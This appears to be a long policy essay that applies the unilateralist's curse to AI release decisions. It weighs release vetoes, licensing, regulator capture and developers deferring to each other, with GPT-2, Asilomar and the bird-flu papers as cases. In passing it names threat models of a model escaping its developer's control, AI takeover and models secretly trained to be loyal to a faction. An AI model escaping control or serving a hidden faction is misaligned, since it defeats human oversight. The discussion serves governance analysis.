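The unilateralist's curse directly supports only giving one body a veto over releases. In the running example, requiring that body's approval cuts the chance of a harmful release from 57.8% to 15.9%, and all five developers can keep working. Shutting down four of them would not reduce that chance further. Once a veto works, the model gives no additional reason to license developers or merge them.

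A licence to develop needs the extra premise that a model can do serious harm even if nobody decides to release it. Suppose all five developers obey a veto, but each has a 5% chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves. The chance that at least one of them loses it is

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

and a veto over releases does nothing to reduce that. A model might also escape its developer's control before release. If training could itself harm everyone irreversibly, the curse would apply to training too, since the most optimistic developer would go ahead. But somebody who accepts the curse can still doubt that training is so dangerous.

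The case for a sole developer needs stronger premises. Its supporters have to show that governments could not secure or restrain several developers, and that the remaining one would not abuse its position. In the theft example, a single project is safer than the five only if its chance of losing the model is below 22.6%, and thieves would probably try harder to get into the only project.

It is hard to find anyone who has argued in print for a single authority on the basis of the unilateralist's curse, though the curse seems to support one. Bostrom and colleagues propose that decision-makers restrain themselves by sharing evidence, allowing for the chance that they are the most optimistic, or deferring to others. Arguments for central control usually start from concerns about misuse, theft or racing between developers.

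### A single Western project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if Western countries merged their attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

Merging Western AI projects into one would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also slow the race and rivals have some reason to outdo each other on safety. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a US government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause. The effect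 on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would probably attract more serious attacks.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No Western rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. It would also work more closely with the government. A small group planning a coup could more easily keep the best systems for itself, or secretly train them to be loyal to the group. The project could let private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but its leaders could abandon this policy, whereas competing developers have to sell their models to survive.

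Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme version of this danger. Whoever first builds AGI must decide whose authority the system will accept, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. That board could become a de facto world government.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their tentative best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The version updated in March 2025 keeps both judgements. They accept that they could be wrong, for instance if only a single project could be made secure, or if AI takeover and the spread of world-ending weapons are much greater risks than dictatorship. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

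They suggest, as one way to govern several projects, requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. Their judgement is therefore not an argument against a release veto, or even against every form of development licensing.

### The case for refusing some releases

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also reject a single project, because they expect China would sabotage or attack an American one before it succeeded. But they make a strong case for keeping some models from the public.

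Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Biology seems to favour attackers, because a pathogen copies itself and a small release can become a pandemic. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with AI could do far worse. They report that some AI systems without safeguards have already outperformed experts on many virology tests.

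They think the same is true of attacks on power grids and water systems. Quick patches protect a web browser, but grid and water operators often can't interrupt service to install an update, and the company that wrote the software may no longer exist. Flaws can therefore remain for years. The damage can also last for years, because a burnt-out power transformer may take that long to replace.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower. Publication would also give the weights to terrorists, who are much more likely than a state to make a biological weapon.

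A developer can withhold a model's weights and still give access to people with good uses for it. For example, it can verify that a customer is a virologist, offer hosted access with fewer restrictions, and end that access if the customer misuses it. This considerably reduces what is lost by withholding the weights, though it doesn't replace everything open weights offer, such as running a model privately.

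A refusal also leaves the option to release later. Suppose a good release would bring its benefits evenly over the next 24 months, and six more months of testing would settle whether the release is good or harmful. Waiting loses a quarter of the benefit if the release is good and avoids all of the harm if it is not. If the possible harm and benefit are equally large, waiting is better unless the release already has more than an 80% chance of being good. If the harm would be ten times as large as the benefit, that threshold rises to about 98%. Real tests rarely settle the question, so waiting is worth less than this example suggests.

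Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They also want compulsory government tests of safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. They warn that an employee might release weights out of a sincere belief in free access. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, but their case does not depend on it.

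They would rather make developers partly liable when someone uses a model to cause serious harm than rely on ordinary licensing, because good practice in AI changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it deters least for the worst harms, such as a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

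The July 2026 open letter defending open weights began with 25 signatories, according to NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly sell closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

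The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and create "single points of failure", and that open models let many more people find and fix faults. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product a company can recall, but it works for an open-weight release only if a test result counts as a demonstration, because any harm in the world would come after the weights were published.

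Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, partly addresses reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He opposes such a ban because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would protect AI companies like his from competition without stopping an attack.

Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones because nobody can withdraw them, but he wants compulsory tests of all sufficiently capable models to settle the question. The testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to some of it because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI.

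Amodei and the signatories disagree less than they appear to in public. Neither wants to ban open weights as a category, and both want rigorous evaluation. They differ mainly over what should happen while the evidence is uncertain. Compulsory tests would amount to a veto only if somebody could block the release of a model that failed. Anthropic had already said in June that it would accept such a power under a proper legal process.

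Amodei's support for harmless open models may also mean less than it seems. *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, the most useful open models would soon have to pass the tests.

Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, objects that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. His objection is a good one if an equally capable model is already public. Otherwise, an attacker has to become a customer or steal the weights, so the power to cut off customers is useful.

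### Brooks on keeping open models behind

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks objects to publishing weaker models while keeping the best ones closed, a policy he saw both OpenAI and Meta adopting. He warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on AI but must rent it from a few companies and cannot properly inspect or adapt it. He would allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that could not be reduced by less burdensome measures. For example, companies that make DNA to order can help control the materials for dangerous weapons.

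Brooks wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave wrongdoers only negligible advantages, but this is hard to maintain after Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. His worry about dependence is more convincing, because customers suddenly lost hosted access to Fable 5 in June.

Brooks would, if necessary, require outside tests before release and a written decision that weighs the risks. The developer would still make that decision, so release would depend on the most optimistic of five developers. But tests that halved everyone's errors would prevent more harmful releases than a single authority with the usual errors.

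*Open Questions On Open Weights* also recommends waiting, but for a different reason. Its author expects governments to ignore warnings but react strongly to the first small disaster, so a campaign for early restrictions would waste political effort. He admits that biology may be an exception, because attacks are so rare that AI might go from slightly useful to extremely useful before anyone attempts one. Waiting could also lead politicians to set up an authority in a panic, and it would probably have broader powers and weaker safeguards than one they had designed beforehand.

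### Refusals that suit incumbents

Companies that sell hosted access gain when an authority refuses a rival's open-weight release. Krikorian cites a Mozilla report finding that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the money, so sellers of closed models have a lot of revenue to protect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies.

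A regulator can be captured without bribery. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which argues for regulation, acknowledges that regulators need expertise from the companies they regulate and may adopt those companies' point of view. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that even without lobbying, firms with many products are likely to get faster approvals and need less evidence. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that licensing will shut out many newcomers because it makes an activity unlawful until the applicant proves its case.

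Other groups would lobby the regulator alongside AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a central regulator as a "legal chokepoint" for every group that AI threatens. Professional bodies, for example, might demand that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with their members' work.

Capture can be hard to detect from the overall approval rate. Suppose an authority overestimates the value of incumbents' releases by 0.5 and underestimates newcomers' by 0.5, on top of the usual errors. It then refuses 6.7% of the incumbents' good releases and 30.9% of the newcomers', and it approves 30.9% of the incumbents' harmful releases. If the two groups apply equally often and half of each group's candidates are good, the authority approves 50% of all applications, as an unbiased one would. The bias shows only in the separate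 approval rates, which are 62% for incumbents and 38% for newcomers.

### Permission as political leverage

*Frontier AI Regulation* warns that narrow political interests, or a corrupt or authoritarian government, could abuse the power to restrain AI. An official could do this by delaying a release, without ever refusing it. A model may lose much of its commercial value in the few months that a court case takes, so its developer has good reason to offer the official a concession instead of suing.

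Anthropic made security commitments to get the controls on its models lifted, but an official could use controls in the same way to obtain political favours. Willison considers the open letter a reasonable precaution against government limits, given what happened to Fable 5.

### Capabilities kept for a few

When an authority vetoes a release, the developer still has the model, and the government may have had access to it for testing. If the model is good at finding software flaws, a refusal leaves that ability with the few organisations that already have access. The developer could also use the model internally to speed up its research and extend its lead.

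Amodei's greatest fear is of this kind. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. A release authority could do nothing about such a model, because nobody would apply to release it. He is concerned with authoritarian governments, but a democratic government could also become dangerous if it had capabilities that its courts, press and opposition could neither use nor examine. A sole developer working closely with the government would make this danger much worse.

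### Mistakes that nobody else can correct

If one of several independent developers wrongly rejects a good release, another will probably go ahead with it, but a single authority's mistaken refusal binds every developer it governs.

An authority may find it harder to learn from refusing a good model than from approving a harmful one. The damage from a harmful model may well become public, and officials may lose their jobs over it, but no one can observe the medicine that a small laboratory would have developed with a model that was refused. Officials who hear mainly about harmful approvals will tend to become more cautious, even if their estimates were unbiased at first.

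### Would safeguards work?

Limiting the authority's scope does the most to reduce the damage. Suppose developers finish 100 models a year, of which 95 would do good, and the five harmful ones are all among the ten most capable. An authority that reviews every model and makes the usual errors will block about 15 good ones a year. If it reviews only the ten most capable, it will block fewer than one good model a year on average and stop as many harmful ones. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, which would similarly leave low-risk models alone. But the boundary would need to change regularly as models improve, and incumbents would have a reason to lobby each time.

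Publishing the reasons for the authority's decisions would help outsiders detect capture and political pressure. But publishing them in full could be dangerous, because an exact account of what a model can do might guide attackers towards similar models. The authority could still publish its standards, its delays and its approval rates for different kinds of applicant, and give the secret details to a court or an independent inspector.

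Appeals need careful design because they can create a second decider. If a developer can take a refusal to a second body with independent errors, and approval from either body is enough, a harmful release goes ahead 29.2% of the time instead of 15.9%. If the second body instead combines its own evidence with the authority's and can also reconsider approvals before release, the rates of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal each fall to 7.9%. An appeal limited to bias or improper motives would protect against abuse without giving every harmful release another chance at approval.

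Expiry dates on refusals can have a similar flaw. If refusals lapse each year and the authority assesses the model afresh, with independent errors, a harmful release has a 57.8% chance of approval within five years, the same as if five developers were each free to release it. It would be safer to reopen a refusal only when there was new evidence, such as a better defence or an equally capable public model. An expiry date suits the authority's own mandate better, because legislators would have to renew its powers deliberately, though the companies it favoured would lobby for renewal.

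Dividing approval between bodies makes capture harder, but the protection this gives depends on the voting rule. If two bodies must both approve a release, capturing either one is enough to block every newcomer. Under majority rule among three, one member that always refuses newcomers would make the group reject 29.2% of newcomers' good releases, compared with 6.8% if all three judged fairly and 100% if a single authority were captured in this way.

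*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a different arrangement, in which governments license several private regulators and each company chooses one. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that such a market would probably resist capture better than a public regulator, without claiming to solve the problem. For irreversible releases, however, it could bring the curse back. If a developer can apply to five regulators and needs approval from only one, the most optimistic regulator decides. Withdrawing the licences of regulators that get poor results may control frequent small harms, but it comes too late after a catastrophic release.

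Limits on the authority's own use of the models it reviews are the hardest to enforce. The law could require it to test models on the developer's servers, keep no copy of the weights, and give other agencies no access. Security agencies might secretly ignore these rules. Separate rules would have to govern what the developer did with a refused model. An authority that can only veto releases does not need to possess the models, and it leaves several developers in business with the expertise to notice abuse. If the authority were instead the only developer, it would have the models, and hardly any outsiders could check what it did with them.

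## Deferring to others without an authority

A developer that takes the unilateralist's curse seriously can hold itself back without waiting for someone to set up an authority. Under the principle of conformity proposed by Bostrom and colleagues, anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act or block alone. The reduction should be just large enough that, if everyone made it, the group would no longer act or block too often.

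The principle specifies how much restraint to show but not how to achieve it. Deciders that can talk to each other may share evidence or vote. If they can't talk, or their talks have failed, each can still correct its own estimate, or keep the estimate but defer to the others in its actions.

### Correcting the estimate

A decider can correct its estimate as careful bidders in an auction do, by asking what the release is worth given that everyone else judged it harmful. Economists call the auction version bid shading. In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule:

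P(V | win) = P(win | V) × P(V) / P(win)

"Win" means that everyone else has declined, so the decider's choice settles the matter. P(V) is how likely each value seemed before anyone looked at the evidence. The others' refusal is evidence of harm, so the calculation lowers the decider's estimate.

A simpler way to apply the correction is a raised threshold. Each decider releases only if its estimate exceeds some amount T, and at least one of N deciders then releases with probability 1 − F(T − V)^N. The best T is the one that gives the highest value of

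∫ V × P(V) × [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

which is the average benefit over all the values the release might have. The working paper assumes that these values follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors do too. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two deciders and about 1 for four. The same calculation gives 1.13 for five and 1.51 for ten.

| Deciders | Threshold | Harmful release made without the threshold (V = −1) | Harmful release made with it | Good release made with it (V = +1) |
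|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 57.8% | 8.0% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 82.2% | 5.9% | 97.4% |

With the right threshold, a group becomes more accurate as it gains deciders, even if they never speak to each other. Five deciders make a harmful release about half as often as a single decider (8.0% against 15.9%) and miss a good one about a third as often (5.1% against 15.9%). So five cautious developers do better than a release authority whose judgement is no better than theirs. A majority vote does better still, making each mistake 3.1% of the time, because it uses everyone's estimate instead of depending on a single very high one.

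The threshold should be higher when a harmful release would do more damage than a good one would bring benefit. Suppose a release is equally likely to be harmful or good, and the harm is ten times the benefit. The five should then require an estimate above 1.70, and they will make 1.7% of the harmful releases and miss 25% of the good ones. A single decider would have to miss 56% of the good ones to be about as safe.

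How high a decider should set its threshold depends on the thresholds the others use. Suppose a release is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1. If the other four release whenever their estimates are positive, a decider needs an estimate above 3.3 to outweigh their refusal (the odds of 790 to 1 calculated earlier). If they have also raised their thresholds, they will refuse many good releases, so their refusal is weaker evidence of harm. If all five use a threshold of 1.14, the other four's refusal favours the harmful value by only about 10 to 1, which an estimate of 1.14 just balances.

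Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this kind of reasoning. A decider has to know roughly how many others there are, how large their errors are and how far those errors overlap. If all five made identical errors, they would need no correction. People also rarely think of the value of a release as a single number. But the exact threshold matters less than having one. If the five rounded their thresholds down to 1, they would make 10.9% of the harmful releases and miss 3.1% of the good ones, which is much better than following their unadjusted estimates.

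### Why disagreement persists

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to offer a better approach. Suppose two perfectly rational people start with the same beliefs about how likely each possibility is, and then see different evidence. If their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on, then their conclusions must be the same.

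For example, suppose two deciders fit the working paper's assumptions and have estimates of +1 and −1.6. Acting alone, the first would release and the second would not. If they share their conclusions, each can work out the other's estimate and give it the same weight as its own. Both then expect the release to be worth (1 − 1.6)/3, or −0.2, so both withhold it.

If this happened in practice, no outlier would be left to make the release. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people often disagree about a project even after sharing all the obvious facts and discussing them at length. The assumption that everyone starts from the same beliefs is especially doubtful. A biologist and a software engineer may have very different ideas of how easily technology causes disasters, formed over whole careers, and no set of test results will quickly bring them to agreement. Companies that keep their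 evidence secret and have reasons to exaggerate would also find it hard to make their honest conclusions common knowledge. The theorem also doesn't cover disagreements about values.

### The imagined vote

Since beliefs may not converge, Bostrom and colleagues also propose deferring in action alone, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A decider can decline to make a release while still believing it would do good. One way to do this without communicating is to imagine a vote among everyone able to make the release, and to go ahead only if a majority would approve.

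If everyone predicted the vote perfectly, the result would be the same as holding it, and the chance of a harmful release would fall to 3.1%. But a decider that knows nothing about the others' views will tend to assume they resemble its own. If its own evidence favors release, it expects the others' evidence to do the same, so imagining a vote doesn't change its decision. If optimists in the minority wrongly think they are in the majority 30% of the time, independently of each other, the chance of a harmful release is 22.7%. The method therefore depends on having some sign of what the others think. When four companies with comparable models have declined to publish them, the fifth has a fairly good sign of their views, though it should consider whether they declined for commercial reasons.

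The decider must also choose whom to include. Counting only those able to release the model leaves out people who could have built it but stopped because they thought it dangerous, which tilts the vote towards release. It also leaves out the public, who will bear most of the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open, noting only that those able to act are often the easiest group to identify.

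### Connor Leahy and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version at first, fearing that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, set out to build his own copy of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model.

He describes the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had no funding and had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. A Google programme lent him specialised chips for free, and he trained the model on them for about a week. The project took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. He said he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

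Leahy published a long essay defending this plan on 6 June and announced on 13 June that he had dropped it. The LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* quotes both at length. In the first essay he argued, among other things, that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He asked anyone who disagreed to contact him, and he read every reply. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked to him for an hour. He learned that OpenAI had debated the decision more thoroughly than he had realised, but he still wasn't convinced that he should withhold the model.

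Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, changed Leahy's mind for reasons that had little to do with GPT-2. He argued that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, even mistaken ones. If they punish delay instead, they will race each other to release first. Leahy complied, but wrote that he still stood by most of his original arguments.

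He deferred to the developer that had raised the concern because he wanted others to follow the same norm later. He did not decide by imagining a vote. By his own account, many, perhaps most, of the people who wrote to him fully supported publication.

Leahy also gave up less than it first appeared when he withheld his model. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, he admits that he had tested it badly, for instance by letting training data mix with test data. OpenAI helped him to measure it properly. On two standard tests of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and 8.63, while his copy scored 43.79 and 109.47. He thought his copy was no more dangerous at writing text than the small version OpenAI had already published, although someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better one. A commenter on the LessWrong post calls his decision purely symbolic and suspects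 that friendly attention from prestigious researchers influenced him. The case shows that a determined outsider can listen and change course, but not that Leahy would have done so if his model had worked and made him famous.

### The copy that came out

In August 2019 OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model. Before the end of the month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published one.

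In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that the two students had no previous experience with language models. They value the computing at about $50,000 and thank the same Google programme that had helped Leahy. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most tests. They argue that so many others could copy GPT-2 that withholding one more copy would achieve little, and that such models are the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that OpenAI's caution slowed research into countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

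Leahy and the Brown students had similar skills and the same supplier of chips, and both said they were trying to serve the public, but they reached opposite decisions. Once the Brown students published their model, anyone could have one like GPT-2, even though at least five other groups had held back. This fits the unilateralist's curse, except that the release may not have been harmful. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 itself in November, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that it had found minimal evidence of misuse. If the Brown students' release did some good, the groups that held back were making a small mistake, and the students prevented it from keeping the model from the public.

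Five years later, Jack Clark compared the GPT-2 decision to a problem familiar to traders, who may be right about what will happen but are unlikely to be right about when (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). The comparison fits GPT-2, and it makes deference harder to justify for any particular model, because those who hold back may be giving up real benefits to prevent a harm that is still years away.

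### Unknown numbers

A decider can't choose the right threshold without knowing how many others could make the release. When Leahy announced his plan in June, an outsider could easily have thought that only he and OpenAI had a full-size model. OpenAI knew of several more by August, but it found conversations with other groups difficult because the systems were secret and it often wasn't clear whom to contact. The Brown students tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions and never got through.

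If five deciders each believe there are only two and use a threshold of 0.54, the chance of a harmful release is 27.3%, compared with 8.0% at the correct threshold. But if two deciders each believe there are ten, they will miss 48% of good releases instead of about 10%.

The number of people able to train a given model also grows over time. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calculated in January 2026 that training a model of GPT-2's standard cost about $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019. A few dozen groups might have considered it at the 2019 price, and a norm of deference could perhaps have held among them for a while. Almost any hobbyist can afford $73, and the norm cannot hold among all of them. Deference can therefore only delay a release, and the delay is most useful when a capability is new and expensive.

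### One refusal, and what it costs the others

If four of five deciders use the threshold of 1.13 and the fifth follows its own estimate, the chance of a harmful release rises from 8.0% to 21.3%. If the fifth also overestimates by 0.5 for commercial reasons, the chance rises to 35.3%. The other four can do little about this. With values of −1 and +1 equally likely, their best response is to raise their thresholds from 1.14 to 1.43, because a refusal by someone so willing to release is stronger evidence of harm. This lowers the chance of a harmful release only from about 21% to 18%.

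It also leaves even more of the decisions to the fifth developer. In this example the fifth will make 84% of the good releases it considers, while each of the others will make about a third. Users, publicity and talented staff may well go to the developer that releases most. Over several years the cautious developers could lose the standing they need to persuade others to be careful.

Academic researchers face the same pressure. Others in their field expect them to post code and models with their papers, and employers ask for publications in job advertisements. Shevlane concludes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews, that these customs leave new rules of restraint insecure. Even Leahy's restraint applied to only one model. In July 2020, according to the biographical article *Connor Leahy*, he co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to replicate GPT-3 and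 published several large open models.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which four nations agree to vote on a project to cool the planet and to accept the result, while a fifth wants to vote but will go ahead regardless. Excluding the fifth seems fair, since it would influence the others without giving up any freedom, and exclusion might encourage it to agree to be bound by the vote. But a developer that doesn't care about the vote loses nothing from being excluded. A norm of deference works best when the least cautious decider still wants the others' good opinion, as Leahy evidently did.

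### When caution is copied

Some of the groups that held back in 2019 were following OpenAI. Lawfare reports that the developers of GROVER, a similar model, withheld their largest version partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs published a model of 345 million parameters, saying it was the same size as the versions of GPT-2 and GROVER already available. An observer who counted these as independent judgements against releasing larger models would have overestimated the evidence of danger.

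Suppose five deciders consider a release in turn, each seeing only whether the earlier ones declined. The release is equally likely to have a value of −1 or +1. The first decider's estimate is −0.1, so it declines. Taken at face value, that refusal makes the harmful value 5.3 times as likely as the beneficial one, so the second will release only if its estimate is above 0.83. Its estimate is 0.8, and it declines. The third treats both refusals as independent evidence, so it needs an estimate above 1.67. Its estimate is 1.6, and it also declines. The fourth and fifth reason in the same way and decline with estimates of 2.4 and 3.3. All five have declined, even though their estimates average 1.6, which is overwhelming evidence that the release is good.

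The third decider mistakenly counts the first refusal twice, since the second decider declined largely because of it. A third decider that allowed for this would release on any estimate above 1.23, including its own estimate of 1.6. In practice, outsiders seldom know why a company has held back, so they can't easily make this correction.

Deciders can avoid much of this by deferring in action while saying openly what they think. If the second decider had said it thought the release was probably good but was holding back because of the first, the third would have known how little evidence there was against the release. Leahy did roughly this when he published his arguments for release and then withheld the model. A developer can usually give its overall judgement without revealing dangerous details, but its rivals still have to believe the judgement is honest.

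## Consultation and joint decisions

Developers that tell each other honestly what they think of a release are already close to deciding on it together. They can remain separate companies and still decide jointly whether any of them should publish a model above a certain strength. Bostrom and colleagues call sharing data and reasoning a first line of defence against the curse, and suggest a majority vote if disagreement remains. They do not say in detail how a group should move from discussion to a vote, though the order of the steps matters a good deal.

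### Estimates, then evidence, then a vote

A sensible procedure has four steps. First, each decider writes down an estimate of the release's value, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. The deciders then reveal their estimates simultaneously and exchange the evidence behind them. Next, each makes a second estimate using what it has learned. Finally, they vote under a rule they set before the first step. The first three steps resemble the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to combine experts' forecasts.

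Deciders keep their errors independent by writing down their estimates before discussing them. Suppose instead that one of the five deciders speaks first, and the other four move their estimates halfway towards the speaker's before voting. A majority then approves the harmful release 6.2% of the time, twice the 3.1% for five independent votes, because the speaker's error has spread to the others. If all five write their estimates first and then move halfway towards the average, the figure falls to about 1.7%, because the average uses everyone's evidence and not just that of the first speaker, who is often the most senior or most confident person in the room.

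The written estimates also help the group find the source of a disagreement. If four developers estimate a release's value at about −1 and the fifth estimates it at +2, the fifth may have run a test that the others haven't, or made a mistake that they can find. If the second estimates agree, the group can use the record to see who changed their mind and ask whether they did so because of evidence or pressure.

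The deciders should fix the voting rule before they know how the vote will turn out, or they may choose a rule that gives the result they want. If a chair who favours release can accept two approvals after failing to get three, the chance of a harmful release rises from 3.1% to 18.1%. The deciders should also agree in advance on the grounds for a second vote, which can include new evidence but not the losing side's persistence.

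Many groups prefer to talk until everyone agrees. Requiring consensus gives each member a veto, and five unbiased deciders would then miss 57.8% of good releases. A single member that refused everything, out of caution or to hold back a rival, would block them all, whereas a majority could usually outvote it. A veto also lets a member demand something in return for agreeing. When the main worry is catastrophe, an explicit rule requiring four approvals out of five is better than a custom of consensus.

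### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rule gives the vote to those able to make the release. The vote works only if they comply with it, which is a reason to include them, but they may all share a bias. Suppose commercial pressure makes all five developers overestimate the value of a harmful release by 0.5. A majority of them then approves it 17.5% of the time. If four outsiders who are equally accurate but don't share the bias join the vote, a majority of the nine approves it only 4.0% of the time.

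The outsiders need to be fairly expert for this to work. Bostrom and colleagues mention admitting everyone whose ability to evaluate a release passes some threshold. Without a threshold, extra votes may add little. For example, if the five developers are unbiased and the four newcomers make errors twice as large, the chance of approving a harmful release falls only from 3.1% to 3.0%. Whoever chooses the experts can also tilt the vote.

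There is a moral argument for going further and including everyone affected in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who are able to take an action. Two of them favour it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect think it is harmful. A vote among the three agents would approve the action, which seems wrong.

A dangerous AI model affects nearly everybody, and few of those people can read confidential test results. They can still have a view on how much risk a given benefit is worth, which is a question of values that expertise doesn't settle. An elected legislature could therefore choose the voting rule, such as four approvals out of five, and leave the estimates of risk and benefit to experts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning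 the commercial race when it proposed a slowdown in September 2026.

Bostrom and colleagues see some reason to exclude a party that wants to vote but won't accept the result, such as their fifth nation, which means to cool the planet whatever the others decide. In the running example, the chance of a harmful release is 17.0% with or without such a party's vote. If the party favours the release, it will go ahead whatever the result, and if it opposes the release, three of the other four must still approve. The others therefore lose nothing by withholding the vote until the party agrees to be bound.

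Excluding the fifth decider from the exchange of evidence would still be a mistake. If it reads the others' estimates and moves its own halfway towards the average of all five, its chance of making the harmful release falls from 15.9% to 5.7%, so the others can get most of what they want without any commitment from it.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that an experiment might create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science*. Its 11 signatories asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from tumour viruses. They also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

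Bostrom and colleagues use the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments as their example of a group creating a new procedure for making joint decisions when no existing law is adequate. The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The organisers drafted a statement, and the participants voted on it on the last morning. The statement allowed most of the work to resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier, and kept a few experiments off limits.

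Bostrom and colleagues say that the scientists developed the moratorium and the guidelines by consensus, but the consensus was not unanimous. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, opposed the guidelines at Asilomar, and they passed over his objection. A unanimity requirement would have let him block them.

Several things helped the moratorium hold. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of their leaders knew each other. The letter asked for a delay of months, until a planned meeting, so each laboratory gave up little by waiting. Hardly anyone had a product to sell. Most of the American laboratories also depended on public grants, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of its funding. The agreement had been voluntary for about two years by then and might not have lasted much longer without that condition.

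The main weakness of the Asilomar vote was who took part, because nearly everyone who voted wanted the research to go ahead. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda.

### The bird-flu papers

Bostrom and colleagues give a second example from biology. After two studies in the early 2000s seemed to some people to help weapons makers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. The agreement was not legally binding. Its hardest test came in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

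The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could give advice but not forbid publication. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals delayed publication. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which was extended and lasted about a year.

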